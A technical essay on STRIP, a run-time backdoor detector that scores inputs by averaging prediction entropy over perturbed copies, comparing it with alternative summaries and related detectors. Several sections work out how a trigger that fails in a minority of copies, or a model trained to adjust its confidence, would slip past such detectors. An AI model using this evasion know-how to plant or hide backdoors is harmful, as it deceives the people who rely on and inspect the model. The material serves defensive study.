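# Normalised entropy as a backdoor detection score: averaging over perturbed inputs, noise-resistant triggers and the choice of threshold

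## Backdoored models and how the entropy score is computed

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger. The trigger can be a small pattern in the corner of an image, a rare word in a sentence, a noise in a recording, or some other condition the attacker chooses. On inputs without the trigger, called clean inputs, the model behaves as an honestly trained model would. Many security papers use "trojan" as a synonym for "backdoor".

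Normalised entropy is a score for spotting triggered inputs while a model is in use. The detector makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and averages the uncertainty of the predictions. The alterations normally make predictions on a clean input uncertain. A strong trigger keeps the model predicting the attacker's chosen output with high confidence despite the alterations, so the average stays close to zero. The detector therefore flags inputs with low scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *STRIP* (2019), short for "STRong Intentional Perturbation".

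### How a backdoor gets into a model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, with the first backdoor poisoning attack. They built a classifier for US street signs that worked properly except when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it, which made the classifier label it as a speed limit sign. A yellow Post-it note worked as a trigger. The backdoor reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

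Gu and colleagues illustrate why this is possible with two networks side by side, one that recognises signs and one that only detects the sticker, and a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer specifies the architecture. But training can fit both tasks into one set of weights if some of the training examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label. In one of the STRIP experiments, 600 altered images in a training set of 50,000 were enough.

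Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A customer who receives a trained model checks it on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training, and accepts the model if its accuracy is high enough. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so the validation set does not contain it, and the backdoored model passes because it is accurate on clean inputs.

*BadNets* considered two possible attackers, a contractor who trains the model for someone else and a stranger who posts a trained model online for others to adapt. The backdoor can survive that adaptation. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US sign network to recognise Swedish signs, the new classifier lost an average of 25% of its accuracy when the old trigger was in view.

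Recent papers describe much the same routes. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) lists large-scale data collection, outsourced training and the supply chains of companies that sell machine learning as a service. NIST notes that an attacker with limited funds could control, and so poison, a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) adds an attacker who changes a model's parameters while it is running, by flipping bits in the computer's memory. For language models, the standard concern is now public repositories. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes an existing model, uploads the result and waits for people to download it.

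### What a defender can do at run time

Someone who downloads a model rarely gets its training data, so they usually cannot clean that data. The other main defences NIST describes are reconstructing the trigger from the model and inspecting the finished model for signs of tampering. But reconstruction generally assumes the trigger is a fixed pattern, and one well-known inspection method requires the user to train thousands of reference models first.

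There is also a theoretical reason why inspecting the weights cannot be a complete defence. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of networks so that the result is statistically close to an honest model, even for someone who has all the weights. Such a backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different input that the network maps to nearly the same output. This differs from a sticker trigger, so the theorem does not establish that every *BadNets*-style trigger is invisible in the weights, and it does not support any particular run-time check.

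The alternative, which STRIP uses, is to leave the model unchanged and examine inputs as they arrive. STRIP's threat model assumes that the attacker has the full training set, knows everything about the model, and can freely choose the trigger's pattern, size and position. The defender can run the model on any input it chooses and read the output, and has a small set of clean samples. It has never seen a triggered input and does not know what one would look like.

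Query access can reveal more or less of a model's output. The defender in *ArcGen* (2025), a method for judging whole models, sees the probability that the model gives to each class, and STRIP needs the same information. Users can't compute the entropy score if a service returns only the winning label.

With that much access, a defender can test every input before anyone acts on the prediction, and can reject suspicious inputs or pass them to a person. A flagged input is also evidence that the model has a backdoor, since a trigger has no special effect on a model without one. This testing takes extra computation and produces some false alarms, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still describes run-time defences as attractive for deployment.

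### The entropy of one prediction

For each input, a classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability. If there are $M$ classes, the list is $y_1, \dots, y_M$. A model that reads handwritten digits has $M = 10$.

Entropy turns such a list into one number that measures how undecided it is. The measure goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For the prediction on a single image it is

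$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

and the unit is the bit. Classes with probability zero contribute nothing.

Suppose the digit model gives probability 0.98 to the digit 7 and 0.02 to the digit 1. The two terms are 0.98 × 0.029 and 0.02 × 5.644, and the entropy is about 0.14 bits. If the model instead gives 0.5 to 8, 0.3 to 3 and 0.2 to 5, the terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, and the entropy is about 1.49 bits, roughly ten times as much. Entropy has a minimum of zero, when one class has all the probability, and a maximum of $\log_2 M$, when all $M$ classes are equally likely.

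The entropy does not depend on which class has the highest probability. If a model gives 0.98 to the 3 instead of the 7, the entropy is still 0.14 bits, whether or not 3 is the correct digit.

### STRIP step by step

For each input $x$ that arrives, STRIP does the following.

1. It draws $N$ clean images at random from those the defender has set aside. These are the overlays.
2. It blends each overlay with $x$. The blend is linear: each pixel of the result is a weighted sum of the matching pixels in the two images, as if one photograph lay half-transparent over the other. This gives $N$ perturbed copies of $x$.
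3. It runs the model on all the copies and records the list of probabilities for each. The model also processes $x$ itself, in order to give the user the prediction they came for.
4. It computes the entropy of each copy, $H_n = -\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i$, where the $y_i$ are now the probabilities for copy number $n$.
5. It averages them: $H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$. This is the normalised entropy of $x$.
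6. It flags $x$ if $H$ is at or below a threshold, which Gao and colleagues call the detection boundary. The defender sets the threshold in advance from the scores of clean inputs alone.

In an invented example, $N = 4$ and the threshold is 0.30. A clean input whose copies have entropies of 1.49, 0.60, 1.21 and 0.90 gets a score of 1.05, so it passes. STRIP flags a triggered input whose copies have entropies of 0.14, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, because its score is 0.06.

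The paper's example uses MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Acting as the attacker, Gao and colleagues trained a model to answer 7 whenever a nine-pixel square, covering 1.15% of the image, appears in the bottom-right corner. The backdoored model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for the model they trained without a backdoor. It classified 99.86% of the digits with the square as a 7.

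They then took an image of an 8 and blended it in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. For the clean 8, the predicted digit changed from one blend to the next. This is reasonable, because each blend contains two digits, and a model that responds to what is in the image should respond to the second digit too. For the same 8 with the square in its corner, the model predicted 7 on every blend. In a larger trial with a thousand overlays per image, on a 7, a 0 and a 3, the clean images again got a variety of labels and the triggered ones got a single label throughout.

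This illustration uses labels, whereas the formula uses the probabilities predicted for each copy. Changes in label and uncertain probabilities tend to occur together, since a picture that could be an 8 or a 5 is likely to get both, but the formula does not guarantee this.

The gap between clean and triggered scores depends on the task. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Gao and colleagues scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. The lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹, so any threshold between them separated the groups perfectly. With a larger trigger on the same dataset, the two values were 0.092 and 0.005, which are still separate but much closer in proportion.

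The overlays need not resemble the model's usual inputs. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, a follow-up that extends STRIP to text and audio, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) blended traffic signs into CIFAR-10 photographs and CIFAR-10 photographs into traffic signs, and detection stayed perfect in both cases. They reason that an overlay only has to disturb the input strongly, so its source hardly matters. By contrast, the clean samples used to set the threshold must have scores representative of those for the clean inputs that the model will receive in use.

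### What "normalised" means

STRIP normalises entropy by adding up the entropies of all the copies of an input and dividing by $N$, the number of copies. This division keeps scores on the same scale when the defender changes $N$, but it does not change the ranking of inputs if they all get the same number of copies. In many fields, "normalised" instead means that an entropy has been divided by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of classes.

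The maximum score still depends on the number of classes. It is 1 bit for 2 classes, 3.32 bits for 10 and 5.43 bits for 43. A score of 0.9 is therefore close to the maximum for a model with 2 classes but low for a model with 43.

It would be natural to think that dividing by $\log_2 M$ would make scores comparable between tasks. The averages that Gao and colleagues report for clean inputs show that it would not:

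| Dataset | Classes | Highest possible score (bits) | Average score of clean inputs | Average as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), square trigger | 10 | 3.32 | 0.196 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), small trigger | 10 | 3.32 | 0.97 | 29% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 5.43 | 0.53 | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same number of classes, yet clean photographs score about five times as high as clean digits. The traffic-sign task has the highest ceiling but only a middling average. So besides the number of classes, the score reflects how easy the task is, how confident the model tends to be, and how much blending damages that type of image. A typical score for a clean digit would look suspicious among photographs. The threshold therefore has to be set separately for each deployed model, as Gao and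 colleagues note when they contrast STRIP with a method that uses one global threshold.

### How many copies, and what they cost

The entropy from a single perturbed copy is noisy, because one overlay may resemble a clean input and leave its prediction unchanged, while another may change it completely. Averaging over more copies reduces this noise, but each extra copy requires another run of the model. Gao and colleagues used $N = 100$ in their main tests.

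They propose a rule for choosing $N$ that needs only clean data. The defender scores a set of clean inputs, computes the standard deviation of the scores, and repeats with a larger $N$ until the standard deviation nearly stops changing.

A little statistics explains why this works. Clean scores differ from each other for two reasons: some inputs really are easier for the model than others, and each score depends on which overlays came up. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance that comes from real differences between inputs and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between copies of the same input. With independently drawn overlays, the variance of the scores is

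$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $N$ grows, falling to a tenth of its original size at $N = 10$ and a hundredth at $N = 100$. Once the curve is flat, the first term remains, and adding more copies will not reduce it.

On GTSRB the rule gave about ten copies, and $N = 10$ was enough for every triggered input to score lower than every clean one. That separation was found for one strong trigger on one model. A defender can use the rule to determine when the clean scores have settled, but not to predict how triggered inputs will score, because the defender has none to examine.

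STRIP added a modest delay in that setting. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds on the free cloud graphics processor that Gao and colleagues used. Checking an input with ten copies added 6.125 milliseconds, of which blending took 0.1 and the predictions took 6.025. If the ordinary prediction and the check run one after the other, a checked input takes about 2.3 times as long as an unchecked one. But the copies do not depend on each other, so a defender with spare hardware can process them in parallel.

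A small traffic-sign network is a favourable case for STRIP, which needs many predictions per input. In *RAP*, a study of backdoors in language classifiers, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that STRIP and a similar detector need too many predictions to be practical, and proposed a method that needs two per input.

### The error rates

Three percentages recur in nearly every paper on the subject.

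The backdoor's attack success rate is the share of unblended triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For the MNIST model above, it was 99.86%.

The false rejection rate (FRR), which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. Gao and colleagues associate the FRR with the robustness of the detection and the FAR with security. Raising the threshold flags more clean and triggered inputs, so the FRR rises and the FAR falls. Their main result from 2019 is an overall FAR below 1% at an FRR of 1%.

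The plain FAR counts every triggered input that passes the detector, including those on which the trigger failed. In the speech tests of the multi-domain follow-up, many of the triggered recordings that passed did not produce the attacker's output, and most of these kept their correct label. At an FRR of 3%, the FAR for one of the speech models was 5.30% with the recordings where the trigger failed and 3.55% without them. The lower figure is arguably fairer, since an attacker gains nothing when the trigger fails.

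Yang and colleagues calculate their rates using only inputs that the model assigns to one class worth protecting, such as "not spam" in a mail filter. These rates have the same names as STRIP's but cover a narrower group of inputs, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

### The assumption underneath

NIST reports that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Every detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about some property of backdoors. STRIP relies on the assumption that the trigger dominates the prediction whatever the detector blends into the input.

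We can expect this because a trigger that works on any image, in any position and in bad light is far more useful to an attacker than one that works only under laboratory conditions, particularly if the attacker means to stick it on a real road sign. In the multi-domain follow-up, Gao and colleagues summarise the consequence as "stronger the attack, easier to be detected".

Yang and colleagues attribute the trigger's resistance to changes in the surrounding text to how the model is trained. An attacker's training set contains the trigger in many different texts, always with the same target label, so the model learns to ignore the surrounding words when the trigger is present. They tested this on a classifier of Amazon reviews with a backdoor that made it label any text containing the word "cf" as positive. The attack success rate was 99.99% in real reviews, 99.84% when they put the word into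 unrelated sentences from an encyclopedia corpus, and 99.56% when they put it into strings of random words. A trigger that works in random words will still work when a detector swaps some of the other words, provided the trigger itself stays in place.

Gao and colleagues also tried STRIP on a backdoored image model published by another research group. The attack success rate on that model was 97.44%, compared with 100% on their own image models. At an FRR of 3%, STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered inputs on the public model and none on their own models. The comparison is loose because the public model also had a different architecture and trigger, but the result is in the direction the assumption predicts.

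STRIP requires a high survival rate, meaning that the trigger still produces the attacker's output in nearly all of the perturbed copies. Papers usually report the attack success rate instead, which is measured on unperturbed inputs. A trigger can have a perfect attack success rate but a lower survival rate. Gao and colleagues also limit their claim to triggers that work on any input, which excludes source-specific triggers that work only on inputs from classes chosen by the attacker.

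This score can therefore catch a noise-resistant trigger, one that survives almost any blending. STRIP flags predictions that stay confident when blending should make them uncertain, so a more robust trigger pulls the score down towards the threshold. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists "transformation-robust" triggers among the ways around run-time defences, and names perturbation-based detectors as one type of such defence. That warning applies to detectors that flag predictions which change too easily when the input changes, rather than to STRIP.

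## What the average keeps and what it discards

When STRIP checks an input using a hundred perturbed copies and the model has ten classes, the model returns a thousand probabilities. STRIP calculates an entropy for each copy, then averages the hundred entropies into one score. The average doesn't show whether the copies all got the same label, so a clean input can look triggered. It also doesn't show whether a middling score comes from copies that were all somewhat uncertain or from a mixture of very certain and very uncertain ones, so a triggered input can pass when the trigger fails in a minority of its copies.

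### Confident copies that disagree

STRIP's formula averages the entropies of single copies and never compares one copy with another. It therefore doesn't measure how much the label varies between copies, although Gao and colleagues make it sound as if it does when they write that STRIP observes the "randomness of predicted classes".

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model with ten classes gives 0.99 to its favourite class on every copy and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine. The entropy of each copy is

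$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{9} \approx 0.014 + 0.098 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose two inputs have ten copies each. One carries a trigger, and the model assigns all ten copies to the attacker's class. The other is clean, and the model assigns its ten copies to ten different classes. Both inputs score 0.11, even though by STRIP's reasoning the clean one should be the least suspicious input possible, because its predicted class changes with every overlay.

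The published results for handwritten digits suggest that labels can change without the predictions becoming uncertain, although the two usually go together. Clean digits got a variety of labels in the trial with a thousand overlays per image, but the average clean score on that task was only 0.196 bits. Since entropy is never negative, at most about one copy in five can have had an entropy of 1 bit or more. Much of the variety in labels therefore probably came with fairly confident predictions.

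When clean inputs score low, there is little room to set a threshold below them. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger and none of the triggered photographs or traffic signs. The averaging may explain this difference, but so may the digit model's very small size. When Gao and colleagues trained a deeper network on the same digits with the same trigger, STRIP missed none at the same false rejection rate.

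Later papers sometimes conflate STRIP's idea with its formula. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes STRIP as flagging inputs whose labels stay abnormally stable and groups it with detectors that work from labels. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) correctly notes that STRIP needs the full list of probabilities.

### The entropy of the average prediction

A defender can recover the lost comparison by changing the order of two steps. Instead of calculating the entropy of each copy and averaging the entropies, the defender first averages the predictions, class by class, and then calculates the entropy of the result. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$, the average prediction is

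$$\bar y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_{n,i}$$

For the triggered input in the example, all ten predictions are identical, so their average is the same list of probabilities and its entropy is 0.11 bits. For the clean input, every class has an average probability of 0.1, so the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The two inputs had the same STRIP score, but their entropies after averaging are as far apart as possible.

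The gap between the two measures has an exact form:

$$H(\bar y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(y_n) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_n \,\|\, \bar y)$$

The left side is the entropy of the average prediction, and the first term on the right is STRIP's score. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar y) = \sum_i y_i \log_2 (y_i/\bar y_i)$, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The equation follows from writing the logarithm of the ratio as $\log_2 y_i - \log_2 \bar y_i$ and averaging the divergence over the copies. The $\log_2 y_i$ part gives minus the average entropy, and the $-\log_2 \bar y_i$ part gives the entropy of $\bar y$, because $\bar y$ is defined as the average of the copies' probabilities.

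The last term is the mutual information between the label and the copy. It is the average number of bits someone would learn about the label by finding out which overlay went into the blend. In the example it is 3.21 bits for the clean input and zero for the triggered one.

The mutual information between the overlay and the prediction is arguably the quantity closest to STRIP's assumption. If a trigger dominates the prediction whatever the overlay, the two are independent and their mutual information is zero. Mutual information would still be a poor detector on its own, because it is also zero for a clean input whose copies all get the same undecided prediction. The entropy of the average is low only if the copies' predictions are confident and agree.

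The equation comes from information theory, and machine learning researchers now use it to describe uncertainty about predictions. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call it a trivial result, cite a 1965 textbook for it, and give the version for a finite set of predictions. Houlsby and colleagues made it popular with *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), in which a learner chooses to label the input on which plausible models disagree most. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies the method to pictures of galaxies, notes that mutual information is high when models are confident but disagree. The ten confident copies with ten labels show the same pattern.

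In those papers the predictions come from many models given the same input, whereas STRIP uses one model and many versions of the input. The algebra is the same, but the usual interpretation of the terms does not carry over. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The standard measures are average entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information for epistemic uncertainty.

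Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra but reject that interpretation. In one of their examples, one person considers every probability of a coin landing heads between 0 and 1 equally plausible, while another knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The total entropy is 1 bit for both people, although the second knows far more about the coin. The mutual information is 1 bit for the second person and only about 0.28 bits for the first, so the measure of ignorance is lower for the person who knows less.

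*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) repeats the challenge, and the argument has continued since. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites one work that defends the distinction as indispensable and another that calls methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete.

Most of these complaints do not affect a backdoor detector, since a defender can use both quantities without claiming that either measures ignorance. One does apply, which is that the entropy of the average depends on the copies' predictions only through their average. Ten completely flat predictions over ten classes and ten confident predictions of ten different classes therefore both give 3.32 bits. Losing this distinction does not harm detection, because neither pattern resembles a trigger.

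### A trigger that works in most of the copies

The second loss is more useful to an attacker. Let $q$ be the trigger's survival rate. Suppose that the model is completely certain about the copies in which the trigger works, so that their entropy is zero, and that the others behave like copies of a clean input, with an average entropy of $\mu$. The expected score is then

$$q \times 0 + (1-q)\,\mu = (1-q)\,\mu$$

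If the threshold is $\tau$, a triggered input therefore passes, on average, whenever

$$q < 1 - \frac{\tau}{\mu}$$

The right side is the lowest survival rate at which STRIP should still catch the trigger. Gao and colleagues published the values needed to calculate it, with thresholds obtained by treating clean scores as normally distributed. The last three columns below are calculated from those values, not measured.

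| Task and trigger | Average clean score $\mu$ (bits) | Threshold $\tau$ at 1% FRR | Limit at 2% FRR | Limit at 1% FRR | Limit at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GTSRB | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, heart-shaped trigger | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

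At an FRR of 1%, a trigger that fails in three out of ten perturbed copies would usually get past the check on the first CIFAR-10 model. On the traffic-sign model, failing in 16 out of 100 would be enough. A defender who tolerates fewer false alarms has to lower the threshold, and the check then catches only triggers that survive in more of the copies. A trigger can fail this often in perturbed copies without reducing the attack success rate.

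The formula makes several simplifications, including the assumption that entropy is exactly zero in copies where the trigger works. If the model gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, each of those copies adds 0.11 bits, and the limit on the first CIFAR-10 model rises from 0.71 to 0.80. The effect is larger on the traffic-sign model, where a prediction of 0.99 with the rest spread evenly over 42 other classes has an entropy of 0.13 bits. This is above the threshold of 0.081, so such a trigger would go undetected even if it survived in every copy. The model's predictions on triggered inputs in STRIP's own tests were mostly far more confident than that, but an attacker who trains the model has some control over its confidence.

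Using one $\mu$ for all inputs is another simplification, because clean scores vary, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the first CIFAR-10 model. The limit falls to 0.58 for an image whose clean version would score one standard deviation below the average, and rises to 0.78 for one whose clean version would score one standard deviation above it. Images that are easy to recognise even after blending have lower clean scores, so they are a worse choice for the attacker.

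Copies in which the trigger fails may not behave like clean copies, and their entropy could be higher or lower. A partly effective trigger might split the model's output between the attacker's class and the real one, which would increase the entropy. Or the overlay might cover both the trigger and the original object, and the model would then assign high probability to the overlay's class, which would lower the entropy.

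Using more copies does not help with any of this, because the expected score does not depend on $N$, and it can make detection worse. Suppose the survival rate is 0.6 on the first CIFAR-10 model, the threshold is still 0.28, and every failed copy has exactly 0.97 bits. The expected score is 0.39, which is above the threshold, so the input should pass. With ten copies, STRIP would catch about 17% of such inputs, because the trigger sometimes happens to survive in eight or more of them. With a hundred copies, it would catch about 1%. At a survival rate of 0.8, on the other side of the limit, the same increase in $N$ raises detection from about 68% to 98%. More copies bring the score closer to its expected value, which helps the defender only when that value is below the threshold.

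Gao and colleagues examined ten triggered images that scored above the threshold, and so passed the check, on a two-layer CIFAR-10 model. Six had lost the trigger's effect, so the attacker gained nothing from them. The model still gave the other four the attacker's label, "horse". The trigger may have survived in only some of the perturbed copies of these four, or the model may have been weakly confident on every copy. The average entropy does not show which happened, and the paper does not report entropies for individual copies.

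### Other ways to summarise the copies

The table below applies five summaries to five invented inputs, each with ten copies and ten possible classes. "Confident" means a prediction with probability 0.99 on one class. "Undecided" means a prediction with probability 0.4 on one class and the rest spread evenly, which gives an entropy of 2.87 bits. In the two mixed cases, each undecided copy leans towards a different class, and none leans towards the input's original label. Low entropies and high agreement are suspicious.

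| Invented input | Average entropy (STRIP) | Entropy of the average | Entropy of the label counts | Copies that keep the original label | Median entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, confident in all 10 copies | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 100% | 0.11 |
| Triggered, confident in 7, undecided in 3 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 1.36 | 70% | 0.11 |
| Clean, confident, ten different labels | 0.11 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 10% | 0.11 |
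| Clean, undecided, same label each time | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0 | 100% | 2.87 |
| Clean, confident in 6, undecided in 4 | 1.22 | 2.12 | 1.77 | 60% | 0.11 |

Only the entropy of the average puts both triggered inputs below all three clean ones, but I would not read much into that, because it depends on the choice of inputs. A clean input with eight confident copies instead of six would look more suspicious than the partly triggered one on four of the five measures and would tie with it on the median. No summary of the predictions can fix this, because the model's predictions are more consistent for that clean input than for the triggered one.

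The entropy of the average has its own weakness, which is that it rises quickly as soon as a trigger starts to fail. If a trigger fails in five copies out of a hundred, and the model assigns the attacker's class zero probability in those five, the score is at least 0.29 bits. On the first CIFAR-10 model, the same failures would add only about 0.05 bits to STRIP's average entropy. Whether this matters depends on how high clean inputs score on the new measure, which Gao and colleagues do not report.

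#### Counting labels

The measure that best fits the phrase "randomness of predicted classes" uses only the predicted labels and ignores their probabilities. The defender records the label of each copy and calculates the entropy of the label frequencies. This works even when a service returns only labels. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) uses the measure instead to decide whether a whole model has a backdoor. The method searches for a patch that makes the model's predictions on many images as similar as possible, puts the patch on the images, and computes the entropy of the labels. In the paper's tests on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, this entropy separated the two groups perfectly.

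They also prove a bound that is handy here. If a trigger works on at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images and there are $C$ classes, then the entropy of the label counts is at most

$$-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta\log_2\frac{\delta}{C-1}$$

The worst case for the defender is that the trigger's failures are spread evenly over the other classes. For ten classes and a trigger that works 99% of the time, the bound is 0.11 bits. This equals the entropy of one prediction with 0.99 on the top class and the rest spread evenly, because the calculation is the same with shares of images in place of probabilities.

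For a single input, the survival rate would take the place of the trigger's effectiveness. A defender who assumes a survival rate of at least 0.9 could flag every input at or below 0.79 bits, and at 0.7 the cut-off would be 1.83 bits. This has the advantage of limiting missed triggers directly, whereas STRIP's threshold limits false alarms. But the defender cannot observe the survival rate of an unknown trigger, and assuming a lower rate to be cautious puts more clean inputs under the cut-off. The bound also applies to the true shares, and the shares in a small sample of copies can differ from them.

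As the table shows, label counts fix the case where ten copies are classified confidently but with ten different labels, but they fail on the clean input that is undecided in the same way every time. They also give a coarse score. With ten copies, the lowest score above zero is 0.47 bits, which occurs when nine copies share a label and one differs. Ten copies can show at most ten labels, so for a model with 43 classes the score cannot exceed 3.32 bits, although the theoretical maximum is 5.43.

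#### Agreement with the original label

A simpler score is the share of perturbed copies that keep the label the model gave to the unaltered input. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, describes consistency of predictions under perturbation as a primary line of work for defenders who see only a model's outputs, and gives SCALE-UP as an example. SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by numbers such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, rather than blending images, and caps the results at the maximum brightness. It then computes the share of these copies that keep the original label, and a high share is suspicious. Five multipliers allow only six possible scores, which limits how finely a defender can tune the rate of false alarms.

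Guo and colleagues compared SCALE-UP with STRIP using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On CIFAR-10, STRIP was slightly ahead on the *BadNets* attack, at 0.989 against 0.971. It did no better than guessing on two attacks without a fixed patch. It scored 0.475 on WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and 0.498 on ISSBA, which gives every image its own faint pattern. SCALE-UP scored 0.918 and 0.945 on those. All the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time on unaltered images, so failed backdoors cannot explain STRIP's low scores.

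The whole improvement cannot be credited to the agreement score, because the two detectors also perturb the image in different ways and the experiment does not separate the two changes. A trigger may survive brightening but not blending. By itself, an agreement score has the same problem with partial survival as the average entropy. If copies without a working trigger rarely keep the attacker's label, the share of copies that agree is roughly $q$, and the trigger escapes detection when $q$ is below the threshold.

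Guo and colleagues demonstrated the extreme form of this by training a backdoor that does not activate in brightened copies. SCALE-UP's AUROC dropped to 0.467. However, a little random noise considerably reduced this attack's success, while hardly affecting the ordinary backdoor. A defender could therefore add noise to every input as a second defence.

Clean inputs from some classes keep their labels much more often than those from others, which causes false alarms. If the defender has a few clean examples of each class, Guo and colleagues adjust the score for the predicted class, which raises the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.933. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, point out another weakness in brightening the images. Black pixels stay black when multiplied, and white ones are already at the maximum, so a clean black-and-white image hardly changes and keeps its label.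 A white trigger can also disappear as everything around it turns white.

Their alternative leaves the image unchanged and creates a series of modified models by amplifying some of the original model's parameters. The score is the average probability that these models assign to the original label. Because it uses both the label and the confidence, it would separate the two inputs that tied in the arithmetic at the beginning of this section, giving them averages of 0.1 and 0.99. But the defender needs access to the weights, which STRIP does not require.

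Comparing with the original label here, rather than just counting labels, can avoid a false alarm. Hou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that enough amplification pushes any input towards the attacker's class. The modified models may then agree with each other about a clean input but disagree with its original label. The entropy of the label counts would be low, which would raise a false alarm. The agreement score would also be low, but a low agreement score is a sign of a clean input. By the same logic, clean inputs that really belong to the attacker's class should keep their label and look suspicious.

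SCALE-UP has done worse in more recent tests. Huang and colleagues ran it on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and now serve as the image-reading part of many multimodal models. It caught 85% to 92% of triggered inputs in three attacks but also flagged 31% to 65% of clean ones. Of two other detectors that rely on labels, TeCo flagged 40% to 62% of clean inputs and PatchProc flagged 18% to 27%. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and both the networks and the attacks differed from those of 2023, so we cannot tell from these numbers which change made SCALE-UP do worse. The results are still a reason not to assume that clean inputs will lose their labels under perturbation on a new kind of model.

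#### Medians and other quantiles

Statisticians often use a median instead of an average when a few extreme values could distort the average, and partial survival of the trigger looks like a problem of that kind. If the trigger works in more than half of the copies, the median entropy is close to zero however uncertain the rest are. In the table, the triggered input with seven confident copies has the same median as the one with ten. Using the median would lower the minimum survival rate at which a trigger is caught from 0.71 or 0.85 to about 0.5.

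Using a median instead of an average only works if the median copy of a clean input has clearly high entropy, which is doubtful for the MNIST digits. Their clean inputs average 0.196 bits, so at least half of all the copies must have entropies of about 0.4 or less. Many could be near zero, in which case a median would flag many clean digits. The CIFAR-10 average of 0.97 bits could mean that all the copies have about 1 bit, which would suit a median, or that 60% have none and the rest have 2.4, which would not. The defender should check the entropies of individual copies of the clean images already in hand before switching to a median.

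Other quantiles shift the same trade-off. If the score is the 25th percentile of the copies' entropies, a trigger needs to survive in only about a quarter of the copies to be caught, but a clean input causes a false alarm if the model is confident on about a quarter of its copies. The 90th percentile causes far fewer false alarms but misses a trigger that fails in more than about one copy in ten. Extreme quantiles also depend on very few copies, so with $N = 10$ a single unusual overlay can decide the result.

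A defender can use a trimmed average, for example by dropping the most uncertain fifth of the copies. A trigger with a survival rate of 0.8 then scores close to zero. At a survival rate of 0.7, the trigger fails in only one in eight of the remaining copies, instead of three in ten. Trimming also lowers clean scores, so the threshold has to come down too. It therefore helps only if triggered scores fall by a larger proportion than clean ones.

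#### Using two summaries at once

Since the summaries fail on different inputs, a defender might compute two and flag an input if either looks suspicious. Huang and colleagues tested a combination of this kind inside vision transformers. Each layer in these networks has several attention heads, which assign weights to the patches of the image. Their two scores measure how similar the heads' weights are and how much the entropy of the weights varies from head to head.

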